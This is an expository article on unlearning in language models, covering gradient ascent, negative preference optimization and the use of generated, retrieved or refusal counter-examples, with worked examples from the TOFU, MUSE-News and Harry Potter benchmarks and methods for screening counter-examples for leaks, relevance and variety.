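# Safe counter-examples in language-model unlearning: generated answers, retrieved answers and refusals

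## Why unlearning needs a safe answer to learn

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. For language models, the usual reasons are privacy, copyright and safety. A model trained on much of the public internet may repeat someone's social security number or whole passages of a novel. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) add the case of a biology assistant that helps a user overcome obstacles to building a weapon. European and Californian privacy laws also let people demand that their data be deleted. A company can delete a file from a database, but what a model learned from a document is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else it learned.

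Training the model again from scratch without the unwanted data is certain to remove that data's influence. The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* contains those on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. An unlearned model should match the *retrained model*, which never trained on the forget set. But retraining takes far too much compute to repeat for every removal request, so unlearning methods train the existing model a little further instead. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) requires that the computation grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set.

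Most methods of this kind share a form, which Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_f,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y_f\mid x_f;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y_r\mid x_r;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as it performs better on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

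### Gradient ascent

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. Gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction on the forget set, so $\ell_f$ is the next-token loss with a minus sign. In the simplest version, $\lambda$ is zero and the retain set is not used.

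Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, favoured the method because it takes only about as much compute as light fine-tuning and needs only examples of bad output, which are easier to collect than good ones.

Gradient ascent raises the next-token loss, which has no upper limit. Lowering a name's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes no difference to users, but it raises the loss as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy classifier that the gradient stays roughly the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the label, so the steps don't shrink as unlearning nears completion. For a logistic model, they prove that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They call the result catastrophic collapse. In their smallest language-model task, gradient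 ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues could find no pattern.

The loss is not much help in deciding when to stop training either. When Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on harmful examples reached about 60 after roughly 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it returned only blank space to the same prompts. After another failed run of the same length, the model answered an ordinary question about European languages by repeating a formatting label.

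### What should come out instead

Gradient ascent has a second problem, which a better stopping rule would not fix. It lowers the probability of one text without specifying which text should replace it. For example, a question in TOFU, Maini and colleagues' benchmark of invented authors, asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. The model has learned the answer, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Because probabilities must sum to one, lowering the probability of this name raises the probability of other tokens.

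*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works through the simplest case. Suppose the update lowers only the target token $t$ and leaves the proportions among all other tokens alone. As the target's probability goes to zero, the runner-up $s$ rises to

$$p_s'=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

If the target token starts with a probability of 0.80 and the runner-up with 0.15, removing the target raises the runner-up to 0.75. If the runner-up is a synonym, the model still states the same fact. The derivation is idealised, since a real update changes shared weights and so affects the other tokens too. This matters because, by the same paper's count, only 25.5% of the tokens in the answers of TOFU's smallest forget set carry the sensitive content. Plain gradient ascent also lowers the probability of the rest, which are ordinary words needed to form a sentence.

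*SAUL* (2026) shows the outputs of three newer unlearning methods for the Kuwait City question. One gave Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary, the correct answer to a different TOFU question, about an author born in Baghdad. Another began a name and then kept repeating the word "experience". The third gave a made-up name, Leila Al-Sabah, in a fluent sentence. All three would pass a test that only checked whether the true name was absent, but only the last resembles what a model never trained on this author might write. Garbled output is still a problem in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), which shows an example about the same author after unlearning with PDU, a method that flattens the model's predictions on the forget set.

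A retain loss helps, but it does not supply the missing answer. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than those without, but they still saw gibberish after two epochs (passes through the forget set). The model learns from the retain set how to answer other questions, which by definition exclude the Kuwait City question.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a bounded variant, negative preference optimization, which replaces the forget loss with $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))^{\beta}\big)$. The fraction divides the forget answer's current probability by its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient on an example shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely, so in their logistic model the weights drift only with the logarithm of the number of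 steps.

Negative preference optimization is gentler than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. The bound in negative preference optimization also addresses only the drift. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method still gives the model no guidance on how to respond to a forget prompt. In the paper's example, the reply to a question about an author's father is a string of broken fragments.

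Yao and colleagues argued that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful output, and that unrelated or meaningless text is an acceptable result. This seems reasonable for harmful requests, but such text is a poor fit when the aim is to match the retrained model, which writes fluently about people absent from its training data. Mekala and colleagues add a privacy concern that garbled replies on a topic may reveal that someone removed information about it.

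### Three counter-examples for one question

The alternative is to give the model a safe text to learn along with each thing it should forget. This text is called a *counter-example*, and there are three common ways to get one.

A *generated* counter-example is one that a language model writes for a particular forget example. Pang and colleagues sent the Kuwait City question to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with the instruction to reveal nothing private and either admit ignorance or invent harmless details. They print three replies, and all three are refusals fitted to the question. The first begins "I'm sorry, but I don't have any information about a fictional author", and the other two also offer to make one up. A generated answer can also replace the true facts with false ones. Mekala and colleagues asked for plausible alternative facts, and where the true answer gave another author's parents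 as a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, one substitute made them a florist and a chef. For the Kuwait City question, the same method would give a different name.

A *retrieved* counter-example is an existing question and answer that resembles the forget example. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists several TOFU questions worded almost identically to the Kuwait City one, including one about the full name of the author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, whose answer is Moshe Ben-David. That pair would be a natural neighbour if its author is in the retain set, but in some versions of the task he must be forgotten too. Because a neighbour keeps its own question, training on it reinforces answering such questions with a name in a proper sentence, but does not give the model a reply to the question about Kuwait City.

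A *refusal* is a stock answer that fits any question. Maini and colleagues supply a hundred, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one." A refusal takes no effort to write and reveals nothing about the author the question is about. But it doesn't resemble the sentence it replaces, and nothing in it distinguishes the questions the model should stop answering from those it should keep answering.

Smoothed Gradient Ascent, proposed by Pang and colleagues, uses retrieved answers, refusals and generated answers. On TOFU, it uses the nearest retain examples, or "I don't know" when none is similar enough. Elsewhere, it uses generated text.

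### The benchmarks

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the profiles from preset attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, then fine-tuned models on the result. Since the authors do not exist, a model could not have learned about them from any other source. Making a retrained model also takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model again without the forget set. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (2, 10 or 20 authors).

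This control makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the model learns the facts in a short fine-tuning run and not in pretraining, the long first stage where real private data would enter. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* also found forget-set questions whose correct answer already professes ignorance, much as a refusal would. One such answer says there is no public information on whether Moshe Ben-David is working on a new book, so it contains no fact to remove. Still, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, and most numerical comparisons between methods use it.

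MUSE-News uses real BBC articles. Pang and colleagues describe its tests, which measure whether the model can continue a forgotten article word for word, whether it can answer questions about forgotten and retained articles, and whether an attacker could infer from its losses which texts it was trained on. The model retrained without the forgotten articles still scores 20.8 on the word-for-word test and 33.1 on questions about those articles, so a score of zero on either overshoots the standard.

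For the Harry Potter task, the same team used 400 passages from the first book as the forget set and 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text as the retain set. Before unlearning, they fine-tuned models on the book to imitate memorisation. They compared the unlearned model's overlap with the original text to the retrained model's, and checked general ability with nine standard tests and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The remaining motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge, which the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures in language models.

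### How TOFU keeps score

The central quantity is the *truth ratio*, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to false answers with the probability it assigns to the true one. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in the same form. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the data. Length alone lowers an answer's probability, so Maini and colleagues raise each probability to the power of one over the answer's length in tokens. The truth ratio is the average adjusted probability of the false answers divided by the adjusted probability of the paraphrase.

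Suppose the model gives the paraphrased Al-Kuwaiti answer an adjusted probability of 0.60 and the five false names 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15. The false names average 0.12, so the truth ratio is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, which means the true answer is still five times as likely as the average false one. If unlearning brings both the paraphrase and the false average to 0.20, the ratio is 1 and the two are equally likely. Some papers define the ratio differently: Pang and colleagues use a geometric mean over the false answers, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* puts the true answer in the numerator, so a higher ratio means the true answer is more likely relative to the false ones.

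*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's across the whole forget set. The evaluator applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

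These values depend heavily on the number of questions. In Maini and colleagues' checks on Llama-2-7B, a model with no unlearning scored about 0.0005 on the 1% task and about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task, so forget quality on one task is a poor guide to forget quality on another. The score also measures how closely a model resembles one particular retrained model, which is not quite the same as measuring ignorance. A Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU data scored 0.165 on the 1% task but only 0.003 on the 10% task, well under the usual threshold.

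According to the benchmark's paper, a model producing gibberish could also earn a high forget quality, although in the paper's own check a model with random weights scored close to zero on all three tasks. Mekala and colleagues object more convincingly that forget quality depends only on the probabilities of prewritten sentences, so it does not measure what the model actually writes.

*ROUGE-L* does use the model's own reply. It finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference. A reply that gets only a name wrong still shares most of its words with the reference, so the retrained Llama-2-7B scores 0.41 on the 1% forget set in the comparison by Pang and colleagues. That score is the target for unlearning, and a stock refusal can fall far below it because it shares almost no words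 with the reference.

*Model utility* measures performance outside the forget set. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores: answer probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single low score lowers this mean sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give 0.08, where an ordinary average would give 0.80. Because model utility excludes forget-set questions, Mekala and colleagues could find models that did well on both forget quality and model utility but still answered questions about the forgotten authors with nonsense.

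## Writing counter-examples with a language model

Methods that generate counter-examples differ in how much new text they need. An early method, from 2023, only replaced distinctive names with generic ones. Later methods had a language model write a complete answer or news story.

### Replacing the names in Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model from Meta. They decided against gradient ascent because it would also make ordinary words less likely and raise the probability of the next most likely words. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the original model almost always began with either "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" would only raise that of "Hermione".

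They therefore wanted to know what a model never trained on the books would predict for each token in them. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it in two ways.

One way used a second copy of the model, the reinforced model, which they trained further on the books. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If a token's logit is higher in the reinforced model than in the original, the token probably has something to do with the books. Eldan and Russinovich lowered the logits of those tokens and left the others alone:

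$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Here $v$ is the list of logits, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. They set $\alpha$ to 5, so if a token's logit rose from 10 to 11, the formula would lower it to 5. The formula failed on the most famous facts. The original model often gave a character's name such a high probability that further training made almost no difference. Where the original model ranked "Ron" first but the reinforced model ranked "Hermione" first, the formula lowered the logit for "Hermione" and left "Ron" in first place.

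The other way was name substitution. Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to GPT-4 and asked it to list the names and expressions specific to the text, each with a replacement that fit the passage but was not unique to the books. The combined dictionary had about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, Quidditch became Skyball, Ron became Tom and Harry became Jon.

Eldan and Russinovich then went through the books in blocks of 512 tokens. For each block, they swapped in the generic names, ran the original model on the altered text and recorded its prediction at every position. Finally, they trained the model to make the same predictions on the unaltered text. After "Harry Potter studies", for instance, the original model tends to predict words such as "magic". With an ordinary name, it might predict "art" or "the sciences", and training teaches it to predict the same after Harry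 Potter's name. They kept the real names in the input because they wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. If they had only renamed Harry inside the model, a user could make the same swap in the prompt and change the names back in the reply.

Substitution also led models to contradict themselves about names. When Harry walks up to someone and says, "Hi, my name is Harry," the training target for the last word is "Jon", so the model learns that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. The fix was to count only the first appearance of a name in each block towards the loss, and to lower the logits of replacements for names that had already appeared.

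The final version combined both estimates and needed about 150 training steps, which took around one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 such hours for the model's pretraining. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. Most of the effect came from the dictionary, which reached the same familiarity score without the reinforced model but with a greater loss of general ability. The reinforced model alone failed on prompts as basic as the one about Harry's best friends.

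Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by another author. They released the model so that others could attack it, and later papers judged the unlearning less favourably. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) calls the removal "harder than reported". In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), seemingly successful unlearning failed when the model was asked in Russian who Harry Potter is, and its answer named Rowling's novels.

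Later comparisons use the method as a baseline. On MUSE-News, Pang and colleagues list it at 21.2 on questions about the forgotten articles and 28.3 on questions about the retained ones, against 33.1 and 55.0 for the retrained model. But the baseline they describe uses only the reinforced-model formula, without the dictionary. The formula was the weaker half of the original method, so these scores are poor evidence about name substitution.

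A dictionary would not help much with some texts. The Harry Potter books are full of invented words, and Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would transfer to textbooks and other non-fiction, whose content lies more in ideas than in names. GPT-4 had also presumably been trained on text about Harry Potter, which made the books' distinctive words easier to find. A later method by Dong and colleagues, as Mekala and colleagues describe it, treats every noun as a word to replace and so needs no dictionary. If a model rewrites the whole answer, there is no need to choose which words to replace.

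### Three prompts for GPT-4o-mini

For Smoothed Gradient Ascent, Pang and colleagues wanted three counter-examples for each forget example, each either similar in meaning to the forget example or an entirely safe reply. They wrote a separate prompt for each benchmark and sent the prompts to GPT-4o-mini. On TOFU, they used the generated texts only in a side comparison.

The TOFU prompt contains the Kuwait City question but not the true answer. It describes the writers as fictional and forbids private details "even if fictional". It produced three refusals, two of which open with the same sentence and differ only in what they offer to do next.

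The prompt made refusals likely because it gave GPT-4o-mini no facts, a strict rule against revealing anything, and explicit permission to decline. The question required a full name, which is arguably a private detail, so even an invented name might have broken the rule. The replies also call the man a "fictional author", a phrase that anyone adapting the prompt to real people would have to remove.

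For Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini had to continue a passage from its opening text. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, described an assistant with extensive knowledge of the series. It called for accurate answers based on the books, but none that might infringe copyright. The printed example is the first page of the first book, cut off just after "The Dursleys knew that the Potters". In the book, the sentence continues by saying that the Potters had a small son too.

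In one of the generated continuations, which is harmless enough, the Potters were good people with odd habits, so the Dursleys kept the connection secret. In the other two, the Potters were wizards and their son Harry was famous for surviving an attack by Voldemort as a baby. These two avoid the book's wording but teach more of its content than the forget example, whose passage doesn't mention wizards, Voldemort or the boy's first name.

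Again, GPT-4o-mini roughly followed the prompt, since the statement about Voldemort is accurate and not a quotation. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. If a developer only wants to stop the model from reproducing Rowling's sentences, an accurate summary is defensible, and the forgetting score for this task measures only overlap with the original text. But Eldan and Russinovich also wanted to remove the story from their model, and training on these two counter-examples would work against that goal.

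The printed Harry Potter prompt also ends with a request for a fictional news story, which belongs to the news benchmark. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because none of the three continuations looks like news.

The MUSE-News prompt is much more specific. GPT-4o-mini had to keep an article's structure, style and approximate length but replace every name, place, organisation, number and detail of the event. The printed article reports that the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, asked forgiveness from the families of 57 people killed in a train crash. The three rewritten versions are about Vasilia Doroshenko, Alaric Stone and Clara Voss, and none repeats a name or number from the original.

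The three counter-examples, however, are almost the same story. In each, the prime minister of an invented country called Eldoria addresses the families of 42 victims, after a bus collision in one version and a ferry accident in the other two. Three counter-examples should show the model that many continuations are possible, but these differ mostly in the prime minister's name. If GPT-4o-mini used Eldoria for hundreds of articles, the unlearned model might begin to mention it unprompted.

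These are printed examples, one forget example for each benchmark. Pang and colleagues describe no check of the generated texts, so the rate of refusals, leaks or repeated details in the full data is unknown. The examples are still useful because each fault follows naturally from its prompt.

### Changed facts

Mekala and colleagues call their method Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO). Its prompt is a few lines long and contains the question, the true answer and an instruction to write another version with "some alternate plausible facts that change answer details". The prompt has no rule about privacy and no option to decline, and the printed results are all proper answers.

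The same model that will later undergo unlearning writes the counter-examples. Mekala and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1, so the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities. A temperature near zero would have produced the most likely answer five times. They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt, but dropped the examples because they biased the answers.

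Random sampling did not guarantee variety. In place of the civil engineer and the unemployed mother, who are the parents of an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model produced these pairs:

| Answer | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | florist | chef |
| 2 | chef | scientist |
| 3 | chef | scientist |
| 4 | dentist | financial adviser |
| 5 | audiologist | veterinarian |

The second and third answers are identical, so there are four distinct answers, two of which include a "renowned chef". The set is still more varied than the three stories from Eldoria. The answers also change the facts that matter and keep the rest of the sentence plausible.

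The other printed case, a question about how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work, is harder to judge. Four of the five answers link one parent with painting or art and the other with writing or literature. The remaining answer leaves out the parents' jobs and gives his birth in Dhaka and upbringing in Mumbai instead. Mekala and colleagues do not print the true answer, so a reader cannot tell which details the model changed. An open question like this one gives the generator no single fact to replace, and a model trained on facts about the author could easily repeat true details in the new answer.

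### Vague answers and a verification loop

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both invented facts and refusals by using counter-examples that address the question but are deliberately vague. They generated these with DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. They first produced four variants of every forget question, because a model that learns a safe reply to only one wording may still give the real answer to another. Their worked example starts with a request for Isabella Marquez's email address.

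| Variant | Instruction to the generator | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Rephrase and keep the meaning | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" |
| Context | Add relevant detail | Asks for the address of "her professional account at XYZ Corporation" |
| Noise | Add typos or informal wording | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" |
| Logical | Reverse the relationship in the question | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" |

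Some variants did not come out as intended. The template for the logical variant is meant to turn a question about the effect of X on Y into one about the effect of Y on X. A request for an email address has no such relationship to reverse, and DeepSeek-V3 just wrote a more roundabout request for the address. For the context variant, it made up an employer.

DeepSeek-V3 next received each new question with the original answer and wrote a professional-sounding reply without names, dates, places or email addresses. The reply to the context variant refers to "individuals at XYZ Corporation" and points to the company's official channels, so it no longer mentions Isabella Marquez. The reply to the simple variant describes an electronic messaging system that uses "a standard address format associated with her name". This gives away part of the answer, because her real address begins with her first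 and last names, joined by a dot.

The finished model can also produce something similar. Before unlearning, a model trained on the team's privacy data placed a man called Sven Eriksson at a particular house in Stockholm. After ReLearn, it placed him at "a notable location within a prominent European city". This reveals much less than the street address, but a model that had never trained on his data would have no reason to choose Europe, apart from his name.

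The replies then go through what Xu and colleagues call content verification. A language model reads each reply, reasons step by step about whether it exposes anyone's private information, and then answers yes or no. The prompt refers to European and Californian privacy law and classes names, professions, birth dates and awards as public, and parents' names, email addresses and home addresses as private. When a reply fails, the pipeline returns to the previous step and generates a new one. Xu and colleagues say the data in content verification makes up about 1–5% of the dataset, but they don't make clear whether this is the share they checked or the share that failed.

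Finally, they split each accepted answer into the beginning and end of a sentence, so the model learned "conventional electronic communication channels" as a continuation of "Isabella Marquez can be reached through", as well as in reply to a question. They also added general questions from two public datasets, in equal proportion to the rewritten forget data, so that the model would not lose unrelated abilities.

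Xu and colleagues estimate that generating the counter-examples cost about $0.42 for TOFU's 10% forget set and the same for KnowUnDo, a benchmark of sensitive questions and answers written by GPT-4. For KnowUnDo, generating the data and training the model took four hours in total.

### Which model should write

The model due for unlearning can conveniently write the counter-examples. Its text already matches the style of its answers, so training on that text should require smaller changes to its weights. Mekala and colleagues gave this as one argument against stock refusals. Using the same model also avoids sending private records to another company. The disadvantage is that the model has learned the forget set. Mekala and colleagues assumed that, when asked for alternative facts, it would behave much like the retrained model, but they acknowledged that a model that follows instructions poorly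 might reveal the original facts.

To test this, they had a base Llama-2-7b, which had never trained on TOFU, write the alternate answers. On the 10% task, forget quality was 0.71 with the base model's answers and 0.74 with the TOFU-trained model's. The result for the standard version varied by about 0.10 across three random seeds, so a gap of 0.03 means little. Model utility was 0.64 with the base model's answers and 0.62 with the TOFU-trained model's. The unlearned model's replies to forget questions were coherent and consistent with the question 94% of the time with the base model's answers and 88% with the TOFU-trained model's. Training the generator on the forget set therefore had no clear benefit, at least on this benchmark.

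Even an ignorant generator can reveal the true answer, because the AltPO prompt contains it. The base model could not add other facts about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but it could copy her father's job from the prompt. Leaving out the true answer would prevent this, but the generator might then produce the right answer by chance, or write one in a different form. An ignorant model may also be hard to find. Mekala and colleagues suggest using an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it trained on the forget set. This works when the unwanted data came from a recent fine-tuning run, but it is much less practical when they were spread throughout pretraining.

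Outside models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 follow detailed instructions better than a small open model, but they also have their own habits and knowledge. GPT-4o-mini had no information about the author from Kuwait City and declined to answer, but it had learned enough about Harry Potter to supply the name Voldemort. For a famous book, every capable generator may have seen the story in training. GPT-4's knowledge helped Eldan and Russinovich find the words that needed replacing, but such knowledge is a problem when the model writes the replacement text.

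Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, use a language model to write the forget set, the material a model should lose, rather than the safe text it should learn instead. They also compared generators. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote forget sets that worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, while Llama-3-8B did worse with its own biosecurity texts. This is only indirect support for the idea that small models can write useful training data, because a forget set must contain the knowledge that a counter-example has to leave out.

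A direct comparison would give all three types of generator the same prompt and forget set. Mekala and colleagues compared two of the types, and the other teams used only outside models. It is therefore unclear how much GPT-4o-mini and the prompt each contributed to the refusals on TOFU, though the prompt's wording seems enough to explain them.

### Checking for leaks

Xu and colleagues require their answers to contain none of the original sensitive content, stay relevant to the question, and introduce no new sensitive content. The repeated chefs and the three Eldorias suggest that the counter-examples for one item should also differ from one another. These properties need separate checks, because a text can easily satisfy one and fail another.

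A first check for leaks is to look for the key details of the true answer. Xu and colleagues have a suitable measure, although they use it to evaluate finished models. They extract the important names and nouns from the reference answer $a$ and the new answer $b$, ignore those already in the question, and calculate

$$E=\frac{|\text{Entities}(a)\cap\text{Entities}(b)|}{|\text{Entities}(a)|}.$$

If the key details about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents are "civil engineer" and "unemployed", the answer with a florist and a chef scores 0. An answer that kept the civil engineer and changed only the mother would score 0.5. Xu and colleagues consider an item forgotten when the model's score is below 0.3. A developer screening counter-examples would probably want a score of 0, because the model is trained directly on this text.

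Matching details between the counter-example and the true answer will miss a paraphrase. To catch paraphrases, Xu and colleagues use a second model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A counter-example that implies the true answer leaks it.

The Voldemort continuations would probably pass both tests. Apart from a son, they share almost nothing with the rest of the passage, and they do not imply it. The leak appears only when they are compared with the whole book. Checking against one forget example at a time is too narrow whenever the generator can produce facts about the subject that the example does not contain, so the screening should compare each counter-example with the full forget set.

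Partial leaks, such as the hint about Isabella Marquez's email address, need a different test. A developer could take a model that was not trained on data about her and have it guess the true answer with and without the counter-example. If the guesses are better with the counter-example, it leaks information. None of the three teams describes such a test, but it would catch vague answers that leave out every private detail and still narrow the possibilities.

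### Checking relevance and new harm

Mekala and colleagues tested relevance by having GPT-4o-mini grade their unlearned models' replies 0 or 1, and their grading prompt would also work on counter-examples. A reply scores 0 if it is incoherent or contradicts the question. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o-mini, a question about Mohit Khasran gets an answer about "Mohit Khasranav", which scores 0 because the name has changed. In another, a question about volleyball gets an answer about dancing, which also scores 0.

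Any coherent refusal also scores 1 under the same instructions. All three TOFU replies from Pang and colleagues should therefore pass, and a dataset meant to contain invented answers could become a dataset of refusals without the score changing, so the developer needs to count refusals separately. Matching phrases such as "I don't have any information" would catch the printed ones, and a small classifier could find less obvious cases. The acceptable share of refusals depends on what the developer wants the unlearned model to say. The simplest remedy is to remove the option to refuse from the prompt, as Mekala and colleagues did.

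Automatic judges also make mistakes. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to grade how much their model still knew about Harry Potter, found its grades inaccurate, and checked the final model's completions by hand. Reading even a few dozen counter-examples would probably have revealed the refusals, the recurring country and the references to Voldemort, if they were common.

ReLearn's verifier is best suited to finding new harm, such as a home address or a parent's name that the generator has made up. It can detect these from the new sentence alone, but it cannot tell whether the sentence repeats the true answer, because it isn't given that answer. Its prompt enforces a general idea of privacy, while leakage depends on what is in the particular forget set. The prompt's list of public facts makes this worse. For example, an author's date of birth is part of a TOFU profile, which the model should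 forget, but the verifier would approve a reply that included it.

Invented details can do harm even when they expose no secret. Saying that a fictional author's father is a florist affects nobody, but inventing the same detail about a real person creates a false statement about them, and an invented email address may belong to someone. The news prompt largely avoids this problem because Eldoria and its prime minister are fictional. A check on counter-examples about real people would have to look for claims that could damage a reputation and for contact details that might be in use. It would not settle whether false but harmless answers are acceptable.

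### Checking variety

A script could have removed exact duplicates, such as the repeated answer about the chef and the scientist. For near-duplicates, Zhu and colleagues use Self-BLEU on their generated forget sets. Self-BLEU uses the BLEU metric to measure how many short sequences of words each text in a collection shares with the rest. A high score means the collection is repetitive.

Their pipeline has the model list ten subdomains of a topic, then write bullet points for four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD, and finally write the text. Removing these steps made the biosecurity set less varied, raising its Self-BLEU from 0.758 to 0.930, and lowered a combined score for forgetting and general ability from 17.8 to 14.2. On Harry Potter, the combined score fell from 28.1 to 21.7. In cybersecurity it barely changed, so variety does not always help. Mekala and colleagues provide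 more direct evidence about counter-examples. They found that forget quality on TOFU's 10% task was 0.06 with one alternate answer per question and 0.74 with five.

Self-BLEU can mislead when texts are supposed to share a structure, as the rewritten news stories are. A better measure for these stories is how often the replaced details change. The three printed stories have three prime ministers, two kinds of accident, one country (Eldoria) and one number of victims. A developer could run the same count over the whole dataset to see whether the repetition of Eldoria is a coincidence.

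More samples from the same prompt may not add variety, because each sample is independent and the model's most likely details keep recurring. One solution is to choose some details before the model starts writing, for example by drawing the country and the number of victims from a list. Another is to include the earlier answers in the prompt and ask for something different.

ReLearn varies the questions more than the answers. Its four questions about Isabella Marquez look quite different, but all four replies direct the reader to an official or electronic communication channel. This may be enough for the model to give the safe reply when a question is reworded, which was the purpose of the variants. But the replies cover little of the range of answers that someone without the information might give.

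The return loop has a similar limitation. Sending a rejected text back to the same prompt works if the failure happened by chance, as an occasional copied address might, but not if the prompt caused it. The Harry Potter prompt would keep producing accurate facts about Harry Potter, and a strict checker would reject them until someone rewrote the prompt. A high rejection rate for one type of question is therefore a reason to check the prompt before generating more text.

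## Choosing counter-examples from existing data

A developer who has a retain set can take counter-examples from it instead of writing new ones. The model should keep these questions and answers anyway, so they need little checking for leaks or invented harm. The developer still has to choose a few suitable ones for each forget example from a set that may contain thousands.

### The search in Smoothed Gradient Ascent

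Pang and colleagues ran this search on TOFU's 1% task, which has 40 questions to forget and 3,960 to retain. They used bge-large-en-v1.5, an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a forget example has the list $u$ and a retain example has the list $v$, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

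The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

For each forget example, Pang and colleagues ranked the retain examples by similarity and kept up to $K-1$ of the highest-ranked ones that scored above a threshold. The forget example counts toward $K$, so a $K$ of 4 allows three counter-examples. When too few retain examples passed the threshold, they substituted "I don't know".

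Suppose that $K$ is 4, the threshold is 0.80, and the search for neighbours of the Kuwait City question returns the results below. The questions come from TOFU, but the threshold and scores are invented, and the example assumes that all three authors are in the retain set.

| Retain question | Invented score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full name of the author born in Tel Aviv | 0.93 | Fills the first slot |
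| Full name of an author born in Baghdad | 0.90 | Fills the second slot |
| Type of books that Jaime Vasquez writes | 0.64 | Falls below the threshold |

The third slot then holds "I don't know", presumably as a reply to the Kuwait City question, since a stock refusal isn't paired with a question.

Pang and colleagues call the threshold "predefined", but their description of the method and its results gives neither its value nor the number of slots that fell back to a refusal. Both numbers could change what the method teaches. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 would put refusals in all three slots, while 0.60 would put them in none and leave the last slot to the question about Jaime Vasquez. A developer can't simply reuse a threshold from another project, because embedding models distribute their scores differently.

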